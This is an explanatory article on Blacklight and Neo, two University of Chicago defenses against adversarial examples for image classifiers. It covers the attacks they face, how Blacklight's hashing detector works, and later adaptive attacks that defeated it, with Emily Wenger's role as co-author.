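# Blacklight and Neo, two SAND Lab defenses against adversarial examples co-authored by Emily Wenger

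## How attackers fool a deployed classifier, and who wrote the two defenses

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that gives a picture a label, such as a type of traffic sign, a person's name, or a kind of skin lesion. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, deliberate changes that a person would barely notice can make such a network return the wrong label. They call the altered picture an adversarial example. Blacklight and Neo are defenses against adversarial examples from SAND Lab, a computer security group at the University of Chicago, and both appeared at conferences in 2022. Blacklight protects a model that outsiders can only query, and Neo helps an owner whose model has already leaked. Emily Wenger, then a doctoral student in the lab, co-authored both.

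### The wrong label, within a budget

Li, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Blacklight*, write the attacker's goal as two conditions. Let $F$ be the classifier, $x_0$ the original picture, $t$ the wrong label that the attacker wants, and $x_n$ the picture that the attacker holds after $n$ queries. The attack succeeds if

$$F(x_n) = t \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert x_n - x_0 \rVert_p < \varepsilon .$$

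$\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and $p$ determines how to measure that change. With $p = \infty$, the distance is the biggest change to any single pixel value. With $p = 2$, it is the square root of the summed squared changes, which Li and colleagues average over the pixels so that the same budget works for small and large pictures. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) introduce Neo in *Post-breach Recovery*. They write the altered picture as $x + \delta$ and keep $\delta$ within an attack budget, which is the same constraint.

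If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common budget is 0.03, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Li and colleagues found that many attacks without access to the weights failed at 0.03, so they allowed 0.05, and 0.1 for some attacks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. These budgets are laboratory conventions about what a person would overlook, and a real attacker can exceed them.

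Both papers mostly study targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks the label $t$ in advance. Untargeted attacks are easier because any wrong label will do.

### What the attacker has access to

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute a gradient, which shows, for every pixel at once, how much a small change would help or hurt the attack. Projected gradient descent, a standard method, nudges every pixel a little in the helpful direction, trims the total change back to the budget, and repeats. Weights are supposed to be secret, but attackers can steal them through unpatched servers or by phishing employees. Shan and colleagues assume that a valuable model will eventually leak.

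An attacker without the model's weights can still send images to a hosted classifier and read its answers, as any customer can. A query-based black-box attack uses those answers to improve its image step by step. Some services return scores (a probability for every label), while others return only the most likely label. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which such attacks succeeded against commercial systems, including Google's Cloud Vision.

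In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on a model they have full access to, then submits it to the real target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between labels. An outsider can build a substitute model by sending many pictures to the target and training on the labels it returns. According to Li and colleagues, substitutes can produce untargeted attacks on small models such as digit classifiers but do much worse against large models or when the attacker wants a particular label. Blacklight does not address this kind of attack, leaving it to other defenses.

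A stolen model is a far better stand-in for the deployed classifier than a substitute the attacker trains. If the owner notices the theft and trains a replacement on the same data, it will resemble the stolen copy, and attacks computed on that copy may also fool the replacement. Neo is meant for this situation, in which the attacker has full access to the old model but only limited query access to the new one. Shan and colleagues count Blacklight among the defenses that fail once the weights have leaked. An attacker who can compute gradients on a stolen copy doesn't need to send the long run of queries that Blacklight detects.

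### Why a query-based attack repeats itself

Suppose a classifier returns scores, and an attacker wants it to label a photo of a stop sign "speed limit". The original photo scores 0.060 for that label. The attacker brightens a small patch in one corner and the score rises to 0.063, so brightening that patch helps. Brightening a different patch instead gives 0.058, so the attacker should darken that patch. If the second query had been a photo of another street and had scored 0.310, the increase would have been much larger but nearly useless, because everything in the picture changed and the attacker could not tell which change mattered.

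In symbols, if $s(x)$ is the score for the target label and $u$ is some pattern of changes, the attacker estimates the slope in that direction as

$$\frac{s(x + h u) - s(x)}{h}$$

with a small step $h$. The estimate is reliable only for small steps, so the two queries have to be near-copies. It also yields a single slope. A tiny colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and testing them one by one would take 3,073 queries for one full gradient, which the white-box attacker gets in one computation. Practical attacks economise by changing many pixels at once in random patterns, but they still need many rounds.

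The budget also keeps queries close together. Two pictures within $\varepsilon$ of the original are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so an attack that starts from the original and stays within its budget sends only slight variations of one picture.

An attacker who sees only labels can't measure a slope directly, and several attacks work backwards. They start with an image that already has the target label, a real speed limit sign in the example, and make it more like the stop sign for as long as the label stays the same. Near the point where the label changes, the attacker tries tiny changes in different directions and learns a little about where the boundary lies from each resulting label. The useful queries are again very similar to one another.

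Li and colleagues checked this by running eight published attacks on a classifier for ImageNet, a large photo collection. Consecutive queries in an attack were on average 20 to 380 times closer to each other than randomly paired harmless pictures, and Blacklight looks for this closeness.

An attack usually takes between a thousand and a million queries. The table gives results for four of the eight attacks against undefended classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR10, a dataset of tiny colour images. Li and colleagues stopped each attempt when it succeeded or reached 100,000 queries.

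| Attack | Answer it needs | CIFAR10: success, average queries | ImageNet: success, average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, query-limited | scores | 100%, 12,621 | 99%, 11,201 |
| NES, label-only | labels | 89%, 67,126 | 20%, 63,492 |
| Boundary | labels | 95%, 6,082 | 74%, 67,356 |
| HSJA | labels | 100%, 1,205 | 99%, 12,402 |

NES estimates slopes from random patterns, and it works much less well when the scores are hidden. HSJA, a refinement of the Boundary attack that estimates which way the boundary faces, needs only labels, and on CIFAR10 it uses about a tenth as many queries as the score-based NES. The comparison is rough because each attack kept the distance measure from its original paper. Even so, returning only labels does not make a service much safer.

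### The honeypot defense and its defeat

Figures like these apply to attackers who run a published method unchanged. An attacker who knows what a defense looks for can change the method, which security researchers call an adaptive attack. Past failures show why defenses should be tested against such attacks. Shan and colleagues note in the Neo paper that in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defenses, each with an attack designed for it. One of SAND Lab's own defenses was also broken that year.

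In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) proposed setting traps for white-box attackers. They trained the network to give a certain wrong label to any picture carrying a certain pattern, a deliberate weakness they called a trapdoor. A gradient search for adversarial examples tends to find this weakness, and the pictures it produces set off internal activations much like those of the trapdoor. The detector rejects any input whose activations point in nearly the same direction as the trapdoor's signature, a stored average of the activations it causes. The paper reported high detection rates against six standard attacks and several adaptive ones.

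After a conference accepted the paper, Nicholas Carlini of Google Brain offered to test the defense. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) describes the partial break he achieved two and a half hours after first opening the code. He measured the detector by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random harmless one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The defense had a reported AUC of at least 0.97 against earlier attacks.

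Carlini's first attempt was about the simplest adaptive attack there is. He searched for a picture that fooled the classifier and had activations unlike the signature, using a weighted sum of the two aims. The AUC fell to 0.46. The honeypot team had tried the same form of attack on its own defense and had seen it fail, and Carlini wrote that he could not explain the difference. This should worry anyone who reads about adaptive attacks in a defense paper, since a failed attack may only mean that the people running it had not got it to work.

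Carlini then pursued the aims one at a time instead of adding them together. While the classifier still labeled the picture correctly, each step pushed it towards a wrong label, with the part of the step that would affect detection removed. Once the label was wrong, every step aimed to make the picture look harmless to the detector. This brought the AUC to 0.02, and the detector caught none of the attacks even at a setting that would flag 10% of harmless inputs. Keeping the signature secret did not help either. The defense depends on adversarial examples resembling the signature, so an attacker can make a batch of them and average their activations to get a good estimate of the signature.

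The team added Carlini's attacks to the final version of the paper and tried a repair in which the detector compares only a random sample of the activations. On MNIST, sampling 5% of the activations cut the success rate of an attacker who knows the signature from nearly 90% to 40%. The team called these results preliminary, and Carlini did not test the change. A year later, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, including Carlini, attacked the defense on CIFAR10, both with and without random sampling, in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021). With the detector set to flag 5% of harmless inputs, their attack succeeded 100% of the time, compared with the 2% that the original paper had reported for the same budget. The honeypot team confirmed that the new examples got past their detector.

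### The two papers and Wenger's part in them

Huiying Li, Shawn Shan, Emily Wenger, Jiayun Zhang, Haitao Zheng and Ben Y. Zhao wrote the Blacklight paper. All were at the University of Chicago except Zhang, a visitor from Fudan University. They first posted the paper in June 2020, three months before Carlini's attack on the honeypots, and presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2022. Shan, Wenxin Ding, Wenger, Zheng and Zhao wrote the Neo paper and presented it at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in November 2022. The Neo paper's survey of earlier work lists the honeypot defense among those that attackers have broken.

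Wenger is third author on both papers, and the findings are the work of the full teams. She was second author of the honeypot paper. Zhao and Zheng, the last two authors on all three papers, supervised her doctorate, which she finished in 2023. Her dissertation, *Reclaiming Data Agency in the Age of Ubiquitous Machine Learning*, is about a different problem, how people can control or trace the use of their data in machine learning. She joined Duke University in July 2024, and her faculty page, *Emily Wenger*, lists her as Cue Family Assistant Professor of electrical and computer engineering. Her group, Argus Lab, has since published on web scraping, the behaviour of generative models and machine-learning attacks on cryptography, but its publication list includes no further defense against adversarial examples.

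While still a student, Wenger told the membership organisation AI&Faith, in its *Featured Interview*, that the open problem that interested her most was "how and if advanced AI systems can be made safer". In the profile *Emily Wenger* (2023), published by Duke University's Pratt School of Engineering, she said that AI's rapid development calls for "a lot of security and privacy work to keep up with its abilities". Neither piece mentions Blacklight or Neo. Shan, Wenger and four colleagues were more specific about defending models in the honeypot paper. They took the success of Carlini's attacks as proof that researchers should work harder to include "more rigorous, targeted adaptive attacks" in papers on defenses.

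## How Blacklight detects and rejects attack queries

### Why banning accounts did not stop attacks

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) looked for attacks in the similarity between queries before Li and colleagues did. Their paper, *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a stateful defense, which stores past queries and compares each new query with them. The system, Stateful Detection, keeps a separate history for every customer account. A small neural network, trained to place similar pictures close together, turns each query into a list of 256 numbers. The system then averages the distance from the new query to its 50 nearest neighbours in that account's history, and cancels the account if the average is too small.

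Chen and colleagues expected banned attackers to open new accounts, so they counted how many an attack would use up. They assumed each account requires a resource such as a valid credit card or phone number. An unmodified Boundary attack set off 288 detections on average before it succeeded, so fooling the classifier with one picture would take hundreds of accounts.

The other early defense, *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), was instead designed to catch people copying a model by collecting its answers. PRADA measures how far each of a client's queries lies from the closest earlier query with the same label. For ordinary pictures these distances roughly follow a bell curve, and a program that generates its queries at controlled distances distorts the curve. PRADA starts testing for this distortion after about 100 queries. At its strictest setting, it raised many false alarms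 on pictures from cameras approaching a road sign, because successive pictures of the same sign also distorted the curve.

Both defenses check each account's queries separately, and Li and colleagues argue that fake accounts are too easy to get for this to work. In their example, an attack on a classifier protected by Stateful Detection took 328 queries. The defense rejected six of them, and the attacker switched to a new account each time. The classifier answered the other 322, and the attack succeeded. A more careful attacker could send only 30 queries from each account and never trigger the test.

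Better attacks also needed fewer queries, so they used up fewer accounts. Stateful Detection tracks each account separately and can't flag a query until the account has sent 50 others, so it catches at most about one query in 51. At that rate, HSJA, which averages 1,205 queries on CIFAR10, would use up roughly two dozen accounts.

Storing all users' queries in a single history would keep attackers from evading detection by opening new accounts, but Stateful Detection and PRADA are too slow for that. With a million CIFAR10 images stored, Li and colleagues measured 12 seconds per query for Stateful Detection and 3.4 seconds for PRADA, while the classifier itself took 50 milliseconds.

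### From a picture to 50 hashes

Blacklight runs alongside the classifier and reduces each incoming picture to a short fingerprint using a hash function, which turns any input into a number of fixed length. The same input always gives the same number, but the slightest change gives a completely different one, so hashing a whole picture would catch only exact copies. To catch near-copies as well, Blacklight makes the picture coarser and hashes many small pieces of it. Near-copies then still share most of their hashes.

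The coarsening step is called salted quantization. For a pixel value $x$ between 0 and 255, Blacklight computes

$$Q(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{(x + \text{salt}) \bmod 255}{q} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The salt is a secret random number for that position in the picture, and $q$, normally 50, is the width of each level. Take a value of 120 and a salt of 37. The sum is 157, which falls in level 3. If an attacker raises the value to 125, the sum is 162, still in level 3, and the change disappears. The salt hides the points at which a value moves to the next level. An attacker who knew them could change many levels with very small adjustments. Blacklight uses the coarse picture only for detection, and the classifier receives the original.

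Next, Blacklight lays the picture's values out in one long row and slides a window of $w$ values along it, moving $p$ places at a time. A CIFAR10 picture has 3,072 values. With $w = 20$ and $p = 1$, the number of windows is

$$N = \frac{3072 - 20 + 1}{1} = 3053 .$$

Blacklight hashes each window with a one-way function such as SHA-3, so nobody can practically recover the input from a hash. It also mixes in another secret value, which keeps attackers from computing the hashes themselves.

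A rough calculation shows why this suits the attacks. Chen and colleagues give the default noise in the NES attack as 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one brightness step. Each level is 50 steps wide, so fewer than one value in a hundred changes level between two of these noisy copies. Nearly nine in ten windows and their hashes therefore stay exactly the same.

Storing all 3,053 hashes would take too much space, so Blacklight sorts them as numbers and keeps the top $S = 50$. Sorting selects the same 50 each time from the same set of hashes. A fresh random sample for each query would not work, because two samples of 50 from the same 3,053 hashes would share fewer than one hash on average. The choice still looks random to an outsider, who can learn nothing about a window from its hash.

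If the attacker changes a single value enough to move it to another level, at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes change, because each value lies in at most 20 windows. The fingerprint contains only about one in 61 of these hashes, so on average the change affects a third of one fingerprint hash. Occasionally a new hash also pushes an old one out of the top 50, but the average loss stays below one hash, so the two fingerprints remain almost identical.

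### Finding a match and rejecting the query

Blacklight keeps fingerprints from all accounts in one store, which lists the earlier queries that contained each hash. For a new picture, Blacklight looks up the picture's 50 hashes and finds the earlier query that shares the most of them. If the two share more than $T = 25$ hashes, Blacklight flags the new query. The owner resets the store by clearing it every day or two to limit its size.

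Existing tools for finding copied pictures would be a poor substitute. They recognise a picture even after heavy editing, so they also match different photos of the same object. When Li and colleagues tried one of these tools, dhash, it wrongly flagged over 10% of the harmless photos in one test and 67% of the video frames in another.

Blacklight refuses to answer a query it has flagged but leaves the account open. Li and colleagues considered banning the account, but a false alarm would then shut out an innocent customer, while an attacker would open another account. They also considered sending misleading answers, but that would take more computing and record-keeping, and the model's owner would have to make sure that none of the answers helped the attacker. Rejection withholds only one answer per flagged query, which limits the harm of a false alarm but means that Blacklight must flag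 most of an attack's queries to stop it.

### Choosing the settings

The procedure has five parameters. Li and colleagues used nearly the same values for every image task and varied each parameter to see its effect.

| Setting | Default | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| $q$, width of a level | 50 | Attack queries match more often; near 100, false alarms pass 0.1% |
| $w$, window length | 20, or 50 for MNIST and ImageNet | Each changed value alters more hashes, so both false alarms and coverage fall |
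| $p$, sliding step | 1 | Fewer hashes to compute, with little effect on detection |
| $S$, hashes kept | 50 | More storage and work; values below about 20 cause noticeable false alarms |
| $T$, match threshold | 25 | Fewer false alarms, but more attack queries get through |

MNIST needs longer windows because its digits sit on large black backgrounds, which produce many identical short windows.

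The first author's dissertation gives the mathematics behind these choices. Li (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Networks in the Wild*, considers two pictures that differ in $\Delta$ of their $N$ hashes. The probability that Blacklight flags the pair is at most

$$\sum_{k=T+1}^{\min(S,\,N-\Delta)} \binom{N-\Delta}{k}\binom{\Delta}{S-k} \Big/ \binom{N}{S} .$$

This is the chance that a random draw of $S$ hashes from the full set contains more than $T$ shared ones. According to Li, harmless CIFAR10 images differ by at least 2,638 hashes, which leaves at most 415 in common. With 415 in common, a draw of 50 would contain about seven shared hashes on average, and the chance of drawing more than 25 is below one in a billion.

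Because the formula gives an upper limit, it can rule out frequent false alarms but cannot guarantee that Blacklight will flag an attack. The evidence that Blacklight detects attacks comes from measurements, which stayed fairly close to the limit in Li's CIFAR10 test.

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) measured Blacklight's false alarms on a million pictures from each of two collections and simulated attack queries by adding random noise to 100 pictures. Every detection threshold that caught more of the noisy copies also flagged more harmless pictures, and this trade-off became worse as the noise grew.

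### Eight attacks on four classifiers

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues tested attackers who did not know about Blacklight. They ran the same eight attacks, with the same limit of 100,000 queries, against classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs. They ran each attack 1,000 times per classifier, or 500 times on ImageNet, each time with a random starting picture and a random wrong label as the target.

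In all 32 combinations, Blacklight flagged at least one query in every attack before the attack could succeed, a detection rate of 100%. For every attack except the Boundary attack, the classifier answered an average of two to eight queries before the first flag. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded.

Detection rate alone is a poor measure of whether a defense works. Stateful Detection flagged HSJA after about 52 queries, long before the attack could finish, yet HSJA still succeeded every time. Detection coverage, the share of all queries in an attack that the defense flags, matters more because the attacker can learn from every answered query. The table shows the difference on CIFAR10, where attackers moved to a new account after each ban.

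| Attack | Stateful Detection: coverage, attack success | PRADA: coverage, attack success | Blacklight: coverage, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, query-limited | 1.8%, 97% | 0.8%, 97% | 98.3%, 0% |
| NES, label-only | 1.3%, 85% | 0.9%, 85% | 98.7%, 0% |
| Boundary | 1.0%, 86% | 0.8%, 86% | 64.4%, 0% |
| HSJA | 1.7%, 100% | 0.9%, 100% | 97.1%, 0% |

The comparison puts the older defenses at a disadvantage, since neither was designed to stop an attacker with unlimited accounts. But it does show that banning accounts achieves nothing against such an attacker, because every success rate was the same with either defense as without it.

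Blacklight's coverage was above 96% for seven of the attacks on every classifier. For the Boundary attack, it was about 64% on the three tasks with small images and 95% on ImageNet. This attack works backwards, moving slowly toward the original image, so its early queries are less alike and Blacklight took 18 to 42 queries to flag the first one.

The Boundary attack failed every time on CIFAR10. If 36% of its 100,000 queries got through, it received about 36,000 answers, though it needs only 6,082 queries on average without a defense. It probably failed because the answers it received were the less useful ones. To finish, the attack needs answers to near-copies, which Blacklight rejects. Li and colleagues later gave the attack a million queries, and it still never succeeded.

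Li and colleagues also tested Blacklight against Sparse-RS, an attack that searches for a small patch that fools the classifier when pasted onto many different pictures. Blacklight detected every run and flagged at least 97.6% of the queries. The researchers consider this result preliminary because patch attacks of this kind were still new.

### Harmless pictures that look alike

A defense that looks for similar queries may also reject ordinary customers' queries. To measure this, Li and colleagues sent Blacklight a million randomly chosen ImageNet pictures without resetting the store, and it flagged 0.37% of them. They then searched the photo site Flickr for 20 words and tested 80,000 pictures for each. Blacklight again flagged 0.37% on average, ranging from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail".

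Video is harder for Blacklight because neighbouring frames can be almost the same. On more than half a million frames from YouTube videos of faces, its false positive rate was 1.74%. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), which proposes a rival detector, reports a rate of 31.68% for Blacklight on videos whose frames show the same subject and background, compared with 0.23% for its own method. Differences in the footage probably explain much of the gap, since frames taken close together with a still camera share more hashes. Blacklight therefore suits a service that receives unrelated photos much better than one that labels video.

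The Flickr and video figures also leave out exact copies, which Li and colleagues removed before testing. There were about 1,036 per Flickr search, or 1.3% of the pictures, and 33,227 among the video frames, or nearly 6%. Blacklight would have flagged all of them. A real service would also receive exact copies when people upload the same popular picture. The service could return the same answer for each copy without giving an attacker new information, but that would need an extra step before Blacklight.

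Li and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderation systems process 300 million images a day. At a rate of 0.37%, Blacklight would wrongly reject about 1.1 million of them. The rate could be higher at that scale, because more stored entries give each new image more chances to match.

### Storage, speed and a test on text

Each fingerprint takes up 1.6 kilobytes, so a million queries fit into about 2 gigabytes. On a desktop processor, Blacklight needed 4 to 8 milliseconds for a CIFAR10 picture, adding 8% to 16% to the classifier's 50 milliseconds. The time did not grow as the store filled up to a million queries. Hashing the windows took almost all of it, so large pictures take longer. A version for graphics processors was 20 times faster and needed 0.4 milliseconds for a CIFAR10 picture and 20 for an ImageNet picture. By the same ratio, an ImageNet picture would take about 400 milliseconds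 on the desktop processor, so a service without graphics processors would benefit from a larger sliding step.

The 2020 version of the paper covered five attacks and left text for later study. The 2022 version includes a first test on IMDB film reviews. Attacks on text classifiers replace only a few words at a time, so their queries are also near-copies. Blacklight turns each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then coarsens, hashes and compares the numbers as it does for pictures. It uses windows of 10 values, keeps 30 hashes and flags a review when more than 15 match.

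Without a defense, the three attacks in this test succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Blacklight flagged at least 99.7% of their queries, and none of the attacks succeeded. It also flagged 0.49% of harmless reviews.

### Attacks that Blacklight cannot see

One of the two limits Li and colleagues name is the transfer attack, where the attacker may need to send only the finished picture, so Blacklight has nothing to compare it with. They suggest adding ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples so that it learns to label them correctly. On CIFAR10, the combination reduced the success rate of one well-known substitute-model attack to 0%, and Blacklight worked as well as before. But the extra training can make the classifier less accurate. Chen and colleagues, who had proposed the same addition to Stateful Detection, found that it raised the error rate on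 unaltered CIFAR10 pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%.

The other limit is that Blacklight relies on attacks sending similar queries, as existing ones do. A future attack that used dissimilar queries would evade it, and Li and colleagues write that the defense "is not future-proof". Their attempts to evade it mostly failed, but *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) describes adaptive attacks that reached 99% success against Blacklight and three other stateful defenses.

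## Testing Blacklight and later detectors against attackers who adapt

### The Blacklight team's own attacks

An attacker who knows that Blacklight looks for near-copies can try to make their queries less alike. Li and colleagues tested several ways to do this with five of their eight attacks: both versions of NES, Boundary, HSJA, and ECO, which uses scores but does not estimate slopes.

They first added random noise to the queries, or shifted, rotated or enlarged them slightly. Some attacks still worked well with these changes. For example, the score-based NES attack succeeded in all 20 runs against an undefended CIFAR10 classifier when every query was shifted slightly. But Blacklight flagged every attack that would have succeeded without it, and the heaviest noise made all five attacks fail even with no defense. Taking larger steps between queries didn't help either. When the steps were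 increased more than a thousandfold, neither NES attack ever succeeded, and Blacklight still detected every run.

Twenty runs is a small sample. If Blacklight detected only 90% of such attacks, it would catch all 20 about one time in eight. An attack also counts as detected after a single flagged query. For these tests, the paper gives only detection rates, not how often an attacker who ignored the rejections would have succeeded.

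Larger perturbation budgets helped some attacks evade Blacklight. It detected every run of the two NES attacks and ECO at budgets up to 0.2, but it missed many runs of the other two attacks. The table shows its detection rates on CIFAR10, again from 20 runs each, at the normal match threshold of 25 hashes and a stricter threshold of 15.

| Attack | Threshold | Budget 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
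| Boundary | 25 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 40% |
| Boundary | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| HSJA | 25 | 100% | 100% | 55% | 40% |
| HSJA | 15 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 40% |

The stricter threshold raised the false positive rate to 0.74%. Li and colleagues point out that a budget of 0.2 exceeds the distance between some pairs of harmless pictures, so a person might well notice a change that large.

### Why hiding the queries spoils the search

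The team's most elaborate attack targeted the fingerprint by trying to change every window of the picture, so that no hash would match an earlier one. With the salt switched off, the attacker could work out Blacklight's settings by observing which queries it rejected. The attack then succeeded in up to 25% of attempts on CIFAR10 and 20% on ImageNet, and never on MNIST. All the reported rates are multiples of 5%, as 20 runs would produce, so 25% may mean only five successes. With the salt on, the success rate was 0% on all four tasks.

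Li and colleagues then gave the attacker the exact window length, sliding step and level width. The attacker's queries now evaded Blacklight, but the attack had still not produced an adversarial example after 100,000 queries.

They attribute this to a conflict between learning which way to change a picture, which requires comparing near-copies, and hiding from Blacklight, which requires queries that differ a lot. To be certain of changing a hash despite the salt, the attacker had to move a value by a whole level, or 50 brightness steps, about 200 times the default noise in NES. The classifier's answers to such queries reveal little about its behaviour near the original picture, so the search has no consistent direction.

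The conflict is real, but this test exaggerated it because the team's attack tried to change all 50 hashes. Two queries match only if they share more than 25, so an attacker needs to change only about half.

### Using fewer queries or waiting for resets

Blacklight has less to compare when an attack needs very few queries. Li and colleagues tested it against two hybrid attacks, which prepare a starting picture on a substitute model and then refine it by querying the target. These attacks needed about 1,200 to 1,500 queries without a defense, and Blacklight flagged 99% of their queries.

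The team also simulated attacks more efficient than any that existed. In one simulation, it kept only a few evenly spaced queries from real attacks and checked whether Blacklight still detected the attacks. With 50 queries left, Blacklight detected 89% of Boundary attacks and all of the others. With 10 left, detection fell to 48% for Boundary and 31% for the label-only NES. In another simulation, the attacker learned a perfect gradient from each answer. Blacklight detected every attack by one standard white-box method, which took about six queries, and 81% of attacks by projected gradient descent, which took about three.

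A patient attacker can instead stop after each rejection and continue once the owner has cleared the stored fingerprints. Over 100 runs per attack on CIFAR10, HSJA was the fastest and needed an average of 1,092 of these resets, which would take about three years at one reset a day. Boundary would take six years, and the label-only version of NES would take 180 years.

HSJA sent only 1,121 queries over those 1,092 resets, about one a day, because in almost every cycle the second query was a near-copy of the first. The estimate therefore holds only for attackers who don't try to make their queries less alike. An attacker could also work on many unrelated pictures over the same three years, so the delay doesn't limit the number of victims.

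### How rejections help the attacker

Seven months after the Blacklight team presented its paper, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) reported in *Investigating Stateful Defenses Against Black-Box Adversarial Examples* that adjusting the settings of an existing attack was enough to defeat Blacklight. The accuracy of a Blacklight-protected CIFAR10 classifier fell from 82.2% to 6.4%. Li and colleagues, who developed Blacklight, had also changed attack settings but found none that defeated it. Carlini, also an outsider, had similarly broken the honeypot defense with a kind of attack that its developers had tried.

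Later in 2023, Feng and colleagues published a final version under a new title at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security. It describes a general method called Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS). Whenever Blacklight rejects a query, the attacker learns that it was too similar to an earlier one. OARS uses these rejections to estimate how similar queries can be without being rejected, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the defense works. It then keeps the attack's queries just different enough and replaces any that Blacklight still rejects.

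Feng and colleagues applied OARS to six published attacks, with the same budget of 0.05 and limit of 100,000 queries as Li and colleagues. Three of the attacks had to produce a chosen label, and the other three could produce any wrong label, which is easier. The table shows their results against Blacklight on 100 pictures per dataset, with queries averaged over successful attacks only. CelebA-HQ is a collection of celebrity faces.

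| Attack with OARS | Label sought | CIFAR10: success, queries | ImageNet: success, queries | CelebA-HQ: success, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | chosen | 99%, 1,540 | 100%, 10,551 | 100%, 7,719 |
| QEBA | chosen | 98%, 1,294 | 50%, 37,924 | 93%, 8,931 |
| HSJA | chosen | 82%, 1,615 | 50%, 27,620 | 77%, 31,512 |
| Square | any | 93%, 218 | 84%, 173 | 96%, 211 |
| SurFree | any | 81%, 145 | 93%, 1,006 | 98%, 167 |
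| Boundary | any | 98%, 3,302 | 38%, 4,262 | 73%, 1,974 |

Without OARS, all six attacks had a success rate of 0% on every dataset, although in that comparison they stopped at the first rejection. A repeat with 1,000 CIFAR10 pictures gave similar success rates with OARS, from 83% to 99%. SurFree, which searches in random directions, reached 71% to 93% with only part of OARS, replacing rejected queries without estimating a safe distance. This did not help NES, QEBA and HSJA, which estimate slopes from many neighbouring points.

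Blacklight made attacks more expensive, but not by much. NES needed about 900 queries against an undefended CIFAR10 classifier and about 1,500, using OARS, against one defended by Blacklight. Commercial services charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so the difference came to less than a dollar. The largest extra cost, for HSJA on ImageNet, was about $18.

PIHA, which uses a different picture fingerprint, and IIoT-SDA, which protects a malware classifier, also reject similar queries, but they did no better. On every dataset, at least one OARS attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. Against Stateful Detection, Feng and colleagues ran ordinary attacks and changed accounts after each ban. Chen and colleagues had expected an attack to use up hundreds of accounts, but HSJA needed 21, SurFree three and Square two.

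These results overturn the Blacklight paper's claims that rejecting flagged queries keeps persistent attackers from finishing and that the defense withstands attackers who adapt to it. They also weaken the argument about conflicting goals, since many attacks can find a distance at which queries are different enough to avoid being flagged but similar enough to be useful. They don't change Blacklight's record against unmodified attacks. Blacklight may also still be able to detect that an attack is under way, because OARS deliberately triggers rejections. The Blacklight team does not appear to have published a reply.

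### Changing the response or the settings

If rejections help the attacker, the owner could send random labels instead. Feng and colleagues consider this but warn that an attacker might recognise random answers from their pattern, and that a customer who uploaded the same photo twice could get a wrong label the second time.

Hiding the rejections might not be enough, because the attacks in *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) bypassed Blacklight without using them. These attacks use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to tune the search and the evasion together. The researchers also built a stateful defense that can mislead attackers and fully withstood OARS, but they conclude that attackers who keep adapting will get past any defense with fixed behaviour, so the defense has to adapt as well.

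Stricter settings help little. Feng and colleagues made Blacklight flag queries that shared about 15 hashes instead of 25, much as Li and colleagues had suggested for larger budgets. The false positive rate on about a million tiny pictures rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every OARS attack on CIFAR10 still succeeded more than 63% of the time. With other window lengths and level widths, the attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time. When Blacklight and PIHA ran together, they succeeded between 63% and 95% of the time. Feng and colleagues also replaced Blacklight's fingerprint with two existing tools for recognising copied pictures, and NES with OARS succeeded 99% of the time against one tool and 96% against the other.

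They also tried the idea on film reviews. Blacklight completely stopped a standard text attack, as Li and colleagues had found, but a version of OARS succeeded 78% of the time. The OARS version changed a fifth of the words on average, which a reader might notice.

### The limit on detection

Hooda and colleagues, the same six researchers, proved a general limit on how well a stateful defense can detect attacks while keeping false positives low. In their model, the defense turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $H(x)$ and flags two pictures if $\lVert H(x) - H(y) \rVert \le \tau$. The distance between two lists must be at least $K_L$ times and at most $K_U$ times the distance between the pictures. Let $M$ be the average distance between two harmless pictures, $\alpha_{fp}$ the chance that the defense flags such a pair, and $\delta$ the random noise that the attacker adds to a picture.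 The chance $\alpha_{det}$ that the defense flags the noisy copy then satisfies

$$\alpha_{det} \le \Pr\left[\, \lVert \delta \rVert \le \frac{K_U}{K_L} \cdot \frac{M}{1 - \alpha_{fp}} \,\right] .$$

In the proof, a given false positive rate limits $\tau$ to at most $K_U M / (1 - \alpha_{fp})$, because a larger $\tau$ would flag too many harmless pairs. The defense can flag the noisy copy only if the noise is no longer than $\tau / K_L$. Allowing fewer false positives or adding more noise therefore lowers the upper bound on detection.

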